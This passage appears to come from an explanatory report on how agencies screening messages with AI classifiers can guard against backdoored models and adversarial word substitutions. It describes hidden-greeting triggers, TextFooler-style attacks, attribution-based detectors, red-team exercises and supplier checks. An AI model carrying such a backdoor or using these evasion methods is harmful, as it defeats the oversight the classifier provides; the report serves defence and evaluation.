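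A second model is most useful on messages that the first one did not select. If a hidden greeting triggers a backdoor that makes the first model ignore "the attack will be tomorrow", a model without that backdoor should still select the message, and the disagreement will draw attention to it. The models need to have different training data as well as different suppliers, because a shared dataset could give both the same backdoor. A second model helps less against paraphrases, since most paraphrases that fooled one model in Sultana and colleagues' tests also fooled another.

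Attribution patterns can reveal tampering because attacks such as TextFooler look for a few words that strongly affect the label. Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on SHAP attributions to recognise texts in which an attacker had replaced words. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) describes a related detector trained on how much each word changes the model's output. The researchers found that replacing two or three words was enough to fool the model in most sentences, which helps explain why those words stand out. They say they can't be certain which patterns the detector has learned.

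Both detectors were designed for attacks that search for a classifier's weak points to change its label. The word "wedding" in a plausible wedding email may not produce an unusual pattern. The detectors would also have to examine the messages the classifier didn't select, since these include any that successfully evaded it. Even at one extra query per word, checking a million 30-word messages a day would take 30 million extra queries daily. A newer method, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), also uses word importance to detect altered text.

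In an exercise, staff write messages as a target would, and the agency counts how many its system selects. Unlike random sampling, this doesn't depend on finding rare messages. If the system misses 20 of 50 exercise messages, it misses about 40% of such messages, give or take roughly 13 percentage points. The writers should first work without seeing the system's verdicts, as real targets have to, and then with them, to measure how much leaked verdicts would help targets. The agency must keep the invented messages out of its training data, or the classifier may learn the staff's habits instead of the targets'.

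An agency can control its suppliers by getting the model's file and code, computing the highlights independently and finding out who labelled the training examples. These checks make a crude scaffold easier to find, but not a hidden network like the merged one Wang and colleagues built. An agency that trains its own classifier on examples labelled by two people avoids some of these risks, although it may still start from a commercial language model.

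Selection by contacts worked against Zazi, who emailed an account that investigators already knew. But if everyone regularly writes to 100 others, one suspect leads to 100 people, who lead to as many as 10,000 more, nearly all of them innocent. Selecting only direct contacts limits the intrusion but misses anyone who communicates through an intermediary.
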